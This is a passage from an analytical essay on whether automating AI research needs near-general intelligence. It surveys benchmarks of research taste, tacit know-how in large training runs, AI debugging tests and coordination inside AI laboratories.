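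METR has also given models tasks that have no automatic test of success. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of a frontier lab's ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The length of the work probably doesn't explain these results, given what the same models can do in a day of programming. The models seem to have had trouble telling good results from bad ones without a test.

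Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar distinction in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Millidge says that to improve itself without people, AI must set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set the next goal, and keep this up for a long time without going off course. Millidge suspects that this autonomy is another case of Moravec's paradox, hard for AI but so natural to people that they hardly notice it.

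### Four candidate requirements

The physical work in Erdil and Barnett's argument isn't relevant to AI research. Operating programs through their menus is mostly unnecessary too, as is much of the image interpretation, because a model can usually read the numbers behind a chart. Agency and long projects remain difficult mainly when nobody has specified the goal. That leaves four requirements. Each would support the claim that AI research is AI-complete only if research can't continue without it and an AI good enough at it for a frontier lab would also be good enough at it for most other computer work.

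1. Judgment: choosing which experiments deserve scarce chips, and deciding what their results mean. Planning and directing studies was the task that passed from medical science to AI research almost unchanged.
2. Unwritten know-how: the detail that makes real workplaces messy, in Erdil's argument. It is an obstacle so far as a model can't pick it up from code, papers and records, or rediscover it by experiment.
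3. Coordination: keeping many projects consistent with one another and getting agreement on what goes into the main model. Copies of an AI might need fewer meetings than people do, but they would still have to share the same chips.
4. Open-ended exploration: working without a fixed method or a quick test of success. This matters most if, as some researchers hold, current methods can automate only their own refinement and further progress needs a new approach.

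## Judgment about which experiments to run and what they show

Researchers usually call this kind of judgment research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In the earlier example about mathematical text, this meant deciding that the order of the training data was worth studying, designing experiments to separate the effect of timing from that of subject, and explaining why the gain shrank in the largest run.

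Anthropic lists research taste among the things people still do better than its models. This includes choosing important problems and recognizing when to distrust a result or give up on an approach. Whether AI research therefore requires near-general intelligence depends on how general this skill is.

### A general ability or one more skill

One reason to think research taste is general is that it draws on several kinds of judgment. For a benchmark described below, Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) recorded pairs of AI safety researchers arguing over which research proposals were better, then sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23 percent, the two researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases or how future AI would behave. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Only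 9 percent arose because one of them didn't know relevant earlier work. Investors and editors also need a sense of what is likely to work and what would matter if it did, so an AI with this sense might be useful far outside research.

Anthropic suggests that taste might instead be "just another AI capability", which models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Models could plausibly acquire it by seeing the results of many experiments. The senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's story could predict results after years of watching experiments, and a developer can show a model far more experiments than any person could watch. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), the models that best predict which research idea will work have had extra training on past outcomes.

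Training research taste this way requires known outcomes. A small experiment can produce one within an hour, but it can take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and nobody learns what the rejected problems would have yielded. Taste in designing experiments could therefore be an ordinary trainable skill, while taste in choosing problems could be something much broader.

### Designing experiments in TasteVal

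A model that writes excellent code can do well on most tests of AI research even if its ideas are poor. To remove that advantage, Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, divided the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model or person under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, the same model in every run, writes the program, runs the experiment and sends back a report. The Coder may not interpret the results or suggest what to try next. If a description lacks something important, the Coder returns it without running the experiment. Two monitoring models enforce this division.

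The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote and keep secret so no model can train on them. They cover work such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning a model and modelling human preferences. In one unused task, which the paper prints as an example, the Researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of unfiltered Chinese web text but only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally towards the score. So the Researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu, how strictly to filter out spam and how to order the documents, without enough computing time to try every combination.

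Each run allows 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip within 120 hours of elapsed time. After an experiment, the Researcher learns its score on one sample of held-out data. A second sample, which the Researcher never sees, determines the final score.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same Coder and the same budgets as the models, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 then made six attempts at each task.

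The main result is a taste multiplier, which the paper calls the compute multiplier:

*taste multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it*

Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes lower after using all 40 hours, and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes lower, the comparison uses the time the expert took to reach the model's final score. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means that the expert matched o1's 40-hour result in about 7 percent of the time, or less than three hours. A model's overall figure is an average over attempts and tasks. Models far from the experts' level are compared with them indirectly, through other models in between.

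A multiplier of 2 is equivalent to having a chip that runs twice as fast rather than a second chip, because the experiments run one after another and each can build on the last.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Results vary so much from task to task that Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

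A second measure from the same runs shows no such acceleration. It is the final score, regardless of computing time, on a scale where a crude solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1. The leading models' scores on this scale have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

The two measures can diverge because progress within a run usually slows down. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few percent, a model that is only slightly better overall can reach the expert's final score in half the time, for a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 therefore does not mean that its research is 2.3 times as good as an expert's. The time saved is still valuable to a laboratory that is short of chips, and it is the quantity that matters in step 3 of the one-threshold argument, where experiment compute limits what automated researchers can do. The final score is a better measure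 of whether models reach results that experts would not reach at all, and it has improved much more slowly.

### Clean scores and noisy results

The TasteVal tasks are easy to check, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little chance variation. At a frontier lab, researchers often have to invent the measure themselves. To see how much the clean score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher no longer saw any scores or knew how the final score would be calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts they were measured against had seen their own scores. In almost every run, the model sensibly built a substitute test. Opus 5.0 often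 built one from public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and results on that part often predicted the real score poorly.

The transcripts also show a weakness in interpreting results. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

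Models are getting better at predicting experiment results, which saves computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from the benchmark runs and asked models to predict each score from the experiment's description and the run's earlier results. Their baseline was to guess that the score would not change. Even the best possible forecaster would make some errors, because training is partly random. Models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the smallest possible error, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by late 2030. The taste multiplier has recently risen much faster than this, so better prediction is unlikely to explain most of its rise.

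### Wrong turns in real research sessions

Anthropic has tested its models on decisions from its own research. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended question, such as why a training run kept crashing. It then picked 129 moments when the researcher went down an unhelpful path before getting back on track. The models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

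Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64 percent. The comparisons use moments from real work rather than scored benchmark tasks. But the researcher is known to have chosen badly at every one of those moments, so a rate above 50 percent doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researcher. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time.

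In a footnote, it reports a check on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The check shows, as intended, that the judge did not simply favour Claude. If a model wins 64 percent of the time when the researcher is going wrong and 20 percent otherwise, it wins more than half the time overall only if researchers go wrong in more than roughly two-thirds of their decisions. That seems unlikely for good researchers. A model with these win rates would be more useful as a second opinion, if somebody could tell when the researcher needed one.

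### Judging a plan before running it

The Researcher in TasteVal can recover from some bad ideas because it can try them and look at the score. When an experiment takes weeks and thousands of chips, someone has to reject bad plans before running them. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reduced each to its hypothesis and planned experiments, with the results removed. They used reviewers' soundness scores as the correct answers. A plan was sound if its experiments could properly test the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

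Twelve models approved 74.0 percent of the weak plans on average. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9 percent of the weak plans, but their approval of sound plans also fell, from 91.8 to 36.2 percent. Two versions of GPT-5.4 rejected nearly everything. The stricter instruction made most models reject more plans of both kinds without making them much better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, rejecting 72 percent of the weak plans under the strict instruction while still approving 66 percent of the sound ones.

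The conference reviewers had an advantage because they had read the results, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same material the models were given. Under the ordinary instruction, the models approved 64.8 percent of the plans that these experts considered unsound. Only one expert judged each plan, so it is unclear how often a second expert would have agreed. GPT-5.4 detected glaring faults but missed subtler ones. When Ho and colleagues inserted a glaring mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, its approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. All of these results are for models from early 2026 or before, and the TasteVal trend suggests that newer ones may do better.

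Baig and colleagues tested whether models agree with researchers about which research proposals are better. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. At first they agreed on the better of two proposals 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. The resulting benchmark, TASTE, contains 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing.

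Some of the models' errors came from reading the assignment too literally. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and models favoured the proposal that answered its question more directly, despite instructions not to dwell on this. Baig and colleagues report in their summary that Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

The researchers' 77 percent also needs careful reading, because it is the rate at which experienced people agree after a fairly quick look. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with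 them.

Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE but roughly matched the experts on the four TasteVal tasks that also had messy versions. So designing experiments towards a known goal and judging which goals and plans are promising seem to be separate abilities, at least in current models.

### Choosing the problem

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let models propose their own experiments, whereas in all the tests above someone else supplied the question or the proposals. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, with the code, and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. The models also predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Separate agents then ran the experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones.

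A panel of three AI models, two of which were also among the six being tested, judged 194 of 415 proposed experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The proposers were less good at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice was the panel's favourite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick, but they would have done about as well by choosing whichever experiment they had written down first (the difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15). Their predictions were more accurate than assuming the average success rate, but no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five descriptions. Reading the code and searching the literature apparently did not improve the proposers' forecasts.

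Kanke had no human researchers do the same task, so nobody knows whether 38 percent is good. The panel also judged the experiments' value after seeing the results, which is easier than judging it in advance. And the experiments ran for at most 45 minutes on one chip, so choosing among them was a much smaller decision than choosing what a team should do for the next six months.

For larger choices, researchers have compared models' choices with people's. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave eight models a project's goal and results and two possible next directions, one from the project's own authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each of 80 pairs in both orders and chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 percent. In a pilot, ten people chose the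 authors' direction 61.1 percent of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50 percent. Always picking the direction more similar to the existing project would have scored 80 percent, higher than any of the models. Agreement with the authors may therefore partly measure a preference for staying close to existing work.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and checked how well these matched the papers that people published in 2026. Its human baseline was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another, and the agents' ideas reached 18 percent of that level. The agents chose the same problems as people far more often than the same approaches. People also agree with one another more often on problems, because a problem is less specific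 than a method, so the agents' result may not mean that choosing problems is the easier part of taste.

How often a model's ideas match human papers is also a doubtful measure of their quality. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched most often, yet they got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI. However, the same reviewers rated the agents' proposals less likely to succeed than the human papers (50 versus 71 out of 100), and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. So the agents were not simply finding opportunities that people had missed. The test included none of the strongest models.

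An earlier attempt, *TastyBench*, tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of research taste, since a paper can attract them for many reasons besides a good choice of problem.

Experiment design is the only one of the three parts of taste with a test that compares models and experts by results, and the best model is ahead on that test. The score also partly reflects interpretation, since a Researcher who misreads one result will choose the next experiment badly. No test measures interpretation separately, but the transcripts suggest that experts are still better at telling a real gain from chance. Nobody has measured the choice of problems by results. A proper test would have to let models and experienced researchers choose separate problems, fund work on both sets for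 months and compare the results. One of the few hints comes from METR's evaluation-design tests, in which models had to decide for themselves what was worth measuring and did poorly.

This helps the one-threshold argument in one respect. Opus 5.5 can outdo experts at designing experiments although AI still can't do most office jobs, so that part of judgment does not require near-general intelligence, at least where the goal is clear and feedback is quick. Choosing problems could still require it. The difference between these two skills is easy to miss in forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, to see how often better taste alone would make research accelerate without limit. This happened in 88 percent of simulations, up from 51 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.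 Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models are getting better at choosing problems as fast as they are at designing experiments.

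## Unwritten know-how in training large models

Large training runs go wrong in ways that textbooks don't cover, and the people who keep them going depend partly on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that they have not written down or cannot write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a person can recognize a friend's face among thousands without being able to explain how.

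Critics of the one-threshold argument can build on this. Language models learn mostly from text, but laboratories have written down little of their most useful know-how. New employees learn it by working beside colleagues for months, so an AI would have to do something similar. An AI that could learn one job that way could also learn most others, and would already be close to generally intelligent.

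The economist David Autor discussed a broader version of the problem in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer can't write instructions for a task if nobody can state its rules. Autor saw machine learning as one way around this, because it infers rules from examples. Computers now recognize faces very well, although nobody wrote down how to do it. So machines may be able to learn know-how that people can't put into words, if examples of it exist. Whether such examples exist depends partly on why the knowledge is unwritten.

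### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, from a Canadian defence laboratory. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that nobody built a working one from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had talked to people who already had one. Collins later described one detail that caused trouble. A wire between two components had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show length, and at first people didn't realize that it mattered.

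In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- **Relational** knowledge is unwritten but writable. People may keep it secret, fail to notice that others lack it, or never find the time to record it. The length of the wire is an example.
- **Somatic** knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A cyclist can't balance by following the physics of balance, because nobody can calculate fast enough, though a machine might.
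- **Collective** knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Cycling in traffic requires a sense of what local drivers expect. Collins argued that people acquire such knowledge only by taking part in the community's life, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could.

Most of the know-how at a frontier lab is probably relational, meaning that people could write it down but haven't. For example, an engineer may know that one group of machines fails more often than the others, or that a setting has an odd value because a more sensible one once ruined a training run.

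Little of the work depends on somatic knowledge, or bodily skill, since it happens on a screen. The nearest equivalent is an experienced engineer's ability to glance at a chart and sense that something is wrong with a training run, which is similar to recognizing a face. Laboratories have charts from thousands of past runs and records of what happened next, so a model would have plenty of examples to learn from.

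Some of the know-how may be collective, such as a sense of what evidence colleagues will currently accept, or knowledge that a team has but no single member does. Collins also counted fluency in a language as collective, because usage belongs to a community of speakers. Language models have since become fluent by training on text, so machines can learn at least some collective knowledge that way.

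### What public records of large runs contain

Frontier labs rarely publish the problems they have in training, but a few developers have. In 2022 Meta released a logbook of more than 100 pages from the training of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The run used 992 chips and took about two months. According to the accompanying paper, *OPT*, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and staff replaced more than 100 machines.

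Two years later, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78 percent of them. The staff also noticed the run slowed by 1 to 2 percent around midday, because the chips adjust their speed to the temperature. But only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest.

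Meta's engineers used about sixteen times as many chips as their predecessors but had far less to do by hand. They had evidently automated much of their predecessors' night work with programs that detect a fault, remove the affected machine and restart the job. Writing these programs required people who knew which faults to expect, but no artificial intelligence in the modern sense.

*The Smol Training Playbook*, which the AI company Hugging Face published in 2025, describes a less obvious failure. Its team was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion adjustable numbers, on 11 trillion tokens. After about a trillion, nothing had crashed, but the model was scoring worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team had split each layer across several chips, and it eventually found that every chip had used the same random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values.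 As a result, parts of a layer that should have started out different had started out alike. The team corrected the seed and restarted training from the beginning.

Now that this mistake has been published, anyone can read about it, and language models can be trained on the description. Before that it was relational knowledge, as the knowledge about the laser's wire was before Collins's account.

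### What an engineer does about a loss spike

The "loss" measures the prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Sometimes it jumps, and if it doesn't come back down, the rest of the run is wasted. The *OPT* paper explains how Meta's staff dealt with this.

OPT-175B used 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small values. To keep small corrections to the network from being rounded to zero, the training software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before calculating the corrections, and lowered the factor whenever a result became too large to represent. The staff noticed that when the loss rose out of control, the factor collapsed towards zero and the signals in the network's last layer grew sharply. They learned to restart from a copy saved when the factor was still at least 1 and the signals were about to shrink, and to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each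 correction.

They reached this procedure partly by trial and error. At one point they switched to a simpler training method, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor only sometimes rescued the run.

Google's *PaLM* paper (2022) describes about 20 spikes in training loss for a model with 540 billion parameters. After each spike, the researchers returned to a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. When they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy, no spike occurred. The spikes came from particular combinations of data and network state, so cleaning the text would not have fixed the problem.

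When the loss spikes, the engineer has to choose between waiting, rewinding and stopping to look for a bug. Some spikes subside on their own. Rewinding discards hours of work on thousands of chips, and the spike may return if a faulty machine caused it. An experienced engineer would check whether the signals were already growing before the spike, whether a technician had just replaced a machine, and whether an earlier run did the same thing at that stage. A manual could list all of these checks, but it is harder to write down how much weight each one deserves when the run differs from every earlier one. That kind of know-how is difficult to separate from research taste.

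Some of this skill is already less necessary. Meta reports that the Llama 3 training recipe produced few loss spikes and that none required staff to intervene. Within two years, Meta had reduced the manual work of watching runs and keeping clusters healthy, two of the tasks on Epoch AI's list.

### Formulas in place of craft

Choosing a learning rate used to depend heavily on experience. If it is too high the run becomes unstable, and if it is too low the run wastes computing power. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, fitted formulas to the results of many small runs:

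*learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250)*

*batch size = 0.2920 × C^(0.3271)*

Here *C* is the computation used in training, and the batch size is the amount of text processed before each adjustment. If a run uses 1,000 times as much computation, the formulas give a learning rate about 42 percent as high and a batch size nearly ten times as large. A newcomer can apply them without having seen a large run fail.

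*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) took a more theoretical approach, rescaling a network's starting values and learning rates so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the network grows wider. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million adjustable numbers and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model once, and the resulting model outperformed a published model of the same size.

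Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve such extrapolations from small runs. If so, automated researchers could learn a lot about large runs without spending years on them. But such a formula summarizes experience with one family of models. DeepSeek's constants might not suit a different design, and somebody has to recognize when a formula no longer applies.

Skill at small-scale training also doesn't establish that a model could manage a large run. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model gets a single H100 chip and tries to shorten the training time of a small language model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, outperformed its predecessor on this test, but the company cautions that the result doesn't show that the model can design and operate pretraining runs at frontier scale.

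### Bugs that models find and bugs they miss

OpenAI has a more direct test of laboratory know-how, which uses 41 problems from its own research that each took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. In six of them, the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that researchers had found, without being told what to look for. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the testing document released with the model, reports a score of 78.05 percent, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41 problems.

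The other nine are evidence that some debugging skill is still missing. But it is hard to compare the model with people, because a problem could be among the 41 on the list only if researchers had solved it. A different researcher starting with the same files might also fail some of them. The list also omits bugs that nobody at OpenAI ever found, and a model might be able to find a few of those.

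The score was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The company defines High as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In November it concluded that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An assistant at that level could do much of the debugging while someone else stayed responsible for the run.

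Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude examined the running jobs and changed one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, an option meant to help engineers trace errors. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect its staff to take two to three days.

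Anthropic chose this incident to illustrate the most open-ended kind of programming session. Claude succeeded in 76 percent of such sessions in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, so this was a good result but not an unusual one. The incident also suggests why unwritten know-how may matter less to an AI than to a person. An experienced engineer might have remembered that this flag caused trouble, while Claude, as far as the account shows, found it by ruling out other causes.

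Elimination worked well because the jobs crashed often and each test took little compute. The seed error at Hugging Face was harder to find this way because it showed up only after a trillion tokens. A laboratory can't repeat a run of that length dozens of times, changing one setting each time, so it gains far more from somebody who already suspects the right cause. Know-how is probably most valuable where experiments are slow and need a lot of compute, which includes much frontier-scale work.

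### Missing context and missing ability

A model can fail to diagnose a bug because it lacks the skill, or because the crucial fact is in a conversation it never saw. These failures look the same in a benchmark score. OpenAI ran into this difficulty with an older test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which also drew on problems from its own work. It stopped relying on the test partly because a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which meant that scores on them did not measure the models' ability.

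One way to find out why a model failed is to give an experienced researcher from another company the same files. If the researcher also fails, the model probably needed more information. If the researcher succeeds, the model lacked a skill, or perhaps unwritten general experience.

Tests in biology provide some evidence on whether unwritten knowledge is especially hard for models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported results on 156 questions about laboratory procedures that scientists had written down from their own practice and that were not available online. Each question described a subtle error and its result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0 percent, above the 80th-percentile score of 36.4 percent among 12 experts. On another test, about errors in well-known published procedures, it scored 43.5 percent, below the 80th-percentile expert score of 54 percent.

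If the main obstacle were that this know-how is unpublished, the results should have shown the opposite pattern. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and experts, and answering a question about a procedure is much easier than doing it at the bench. Still, the model had apparently learned enough general biology to reconstruct some of what practitioners know from experience. Similarly, a model that understands 16-bit arithmetic might work out why OPT's scaling factor collapsed, even if it had not read the logbook.

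A frontier lab can also give an AI years of code, run logs and chat messages that outsiders lack. Chan and colleagues describe AI companies' data on their own workflows as unmatched. An AI can search far more of this material than any employee could read. But these records are incomplete. A chat thread may include the fix that worked but omit the explanations that an engineer dismissed without writing them down.

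That gap should shrink as agents do more of the debugging, because the commands they run and the results can be saved automatically. But people may lose some of their own know-how. One Anthropic employee says that on some days everything works well, but on others "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. If this is common, a laboratory's staff could become less able to take over when the AI fails.

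### Learning on the job

Even with perfect records, a model may not improve with practice as an employee does. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending in a new student after every mistake. Each student gets written notes on the previous student's mistake, but nobody learns to play by reading such notes. Patel argues that people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they go.

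The comparison fits how most models work. Training sets a model's adjustable numbers, and using the model afterwards doesn't change them. What the model learns during a session stays in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. When the window fills up, models have usually relied on compaction, which means summarizing the work so far and continuing from the summary. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for its coding agent to preserve and retrieve context when the window is full.

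How a system preserves context can greatly affect its performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 percent, even at a lower effort setting, when the setup preserved its internal reasoning between requests. In Patel's terms, the student could now remember the earlier attempts instead of relying on notes. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn was due to memory loss.

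Those puzzles are much shorter than a job at a laboratory, where lessons accumulate over months. A developer can make these lessons last by training the next model on records of the previous one's work. Every copy of the new model then starts with them, whereas a company has to train each new employee separately. The drawback is that a lesson from the second week of a three-month run is most useful in the third week, before anyone has trained a new model on it.

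Whether this know-how makes AI research AI-complete depends on how an AI acquires it. An AI could know everything that Meta's engineers know about training runs and still be far from general intelligence, because knowing why a scaling factor collapses doesn't help with a lawsuit. It takes a broader ability to start with none of this knowledge and pick it up from colleagues, hints and mistakes, as a new employee does. An AI that could do that at a frontier lab could probably do it at a law firm too.

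Models may not need that broad ability if developers train them on the laboratory's own records and let them fill in the gaps by experiment. This would favour the one-threshold argument, since AI could become good at a laboratory's work before it was good at other people's. The approach should work best for methods the laboratory has used for years. When the laboratory changes its methods, or trains at a scale nobody has tried, the old records are less useful and the AI has to learn more of the job while doing it.

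## Communication and organization inside research laboratories

Researchers at a frontier lab spend part of their time competing for chips, persuading colleagues that an idea deserves a larger test, training newcomers, and combining many people's changes into one model. Someone also has to decide whose results to believe and take responsibility for what the company releases. If this work requires a broad understanding of people, that is another reason to think only a near-general system could run a laboratory alone.

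### A year inside OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen spent about a year at OpenAI and described the company in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) three weeks after leaving. When he arrived and asked for the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him that "this doesn't exist", although the company later made one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined once the work looked promising. The head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive".

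This freedom led to a lot of duplication. French-Owen saw three or four prototypes of Codex before the company settled on one, and about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. He considers the best research managers very rare and very influential. They noticed how separate projects fitted together and combined them in a bigger training run. Seventeen people built Codex in seven weeks, after a slightly chaotic merger of two teams. He writes that none of them needed much direction, but they did need "a decent amount of coordination".

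Chips dominated the company's costs, so deciding which team got them was a serious matter. One minor feature of Codex cost as much in chips as the entire infrastructure of Segment, where French-Owen had worked before.

French-Owen worked mainly on a product and learned only the outline of how OpenAI trains its large models. The company had also tripled in size within a year, which probably explains some of the disorganization.

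AI has since replaced some of the contact between colleagues. In August 2025 Anthropic studied how its engineers and researchers used Claude, drawing on 132 survey responses and 53 interviews. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reported that employees often took their questions to Claude instead of a colleague, which left fewer occasions for mentoring and collaboration. An employee whom Anthropic quoted in 2026 said that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", in which asking someone for help with a script created a small debt and some awareness of each other's work. Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration".

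Researchers evidently didn't need favours from colleagues to get a script to run, but they may find it harder to do without the awareness of other teams' work that came with those favours. In the earlier example about mathematical text, the researcher might have heard about another team's plans while asking for help with something else. If Claude helps instead, the researcher has to learn about those plans some other way.

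### What copies of a model would still have to settle

Some coordination, including most status meetings, exists only because researchers are human. People forget things and sometimes leave for a competitor. Other coordination would remain in any large research effort, because chips are limited and many changes have to go into the same model.

| Work in a laboratory today | What would remain if AI did the research |
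|---|---|
| Status meetings and memos | A shared record of what each agent has done |
| Hiring | Choosing how many agents to run, on which models |
| Mentoring | Passing on lessons, through notes or retraining |
| Persuading colleagues | Settling disagreements about evidence |
| Dividing chips between teams | The same task |
| Merging changes into the main run | The same task |
| Answering for a release | Whatever people decide to keep for themselves |

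Epoch AI's remark that automated researchers might not need summary memos concerns the first row. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) draws a broader contrast between agents and human organizations, which can spend a long time in meetings agreeing on a direction before anyone starts work. Passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, and a developer can copy or reassign an agent at any time. Agents might therefore save time by trying things that people would discuss first, at least when the trial doesn't need thousands of chips.

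After a few days on different problems, two copies of a model have different facts in their context windows, and neither can see the other's. Anthropic tested how well such copies combine what they know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but facts that only individual agents knew should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time.

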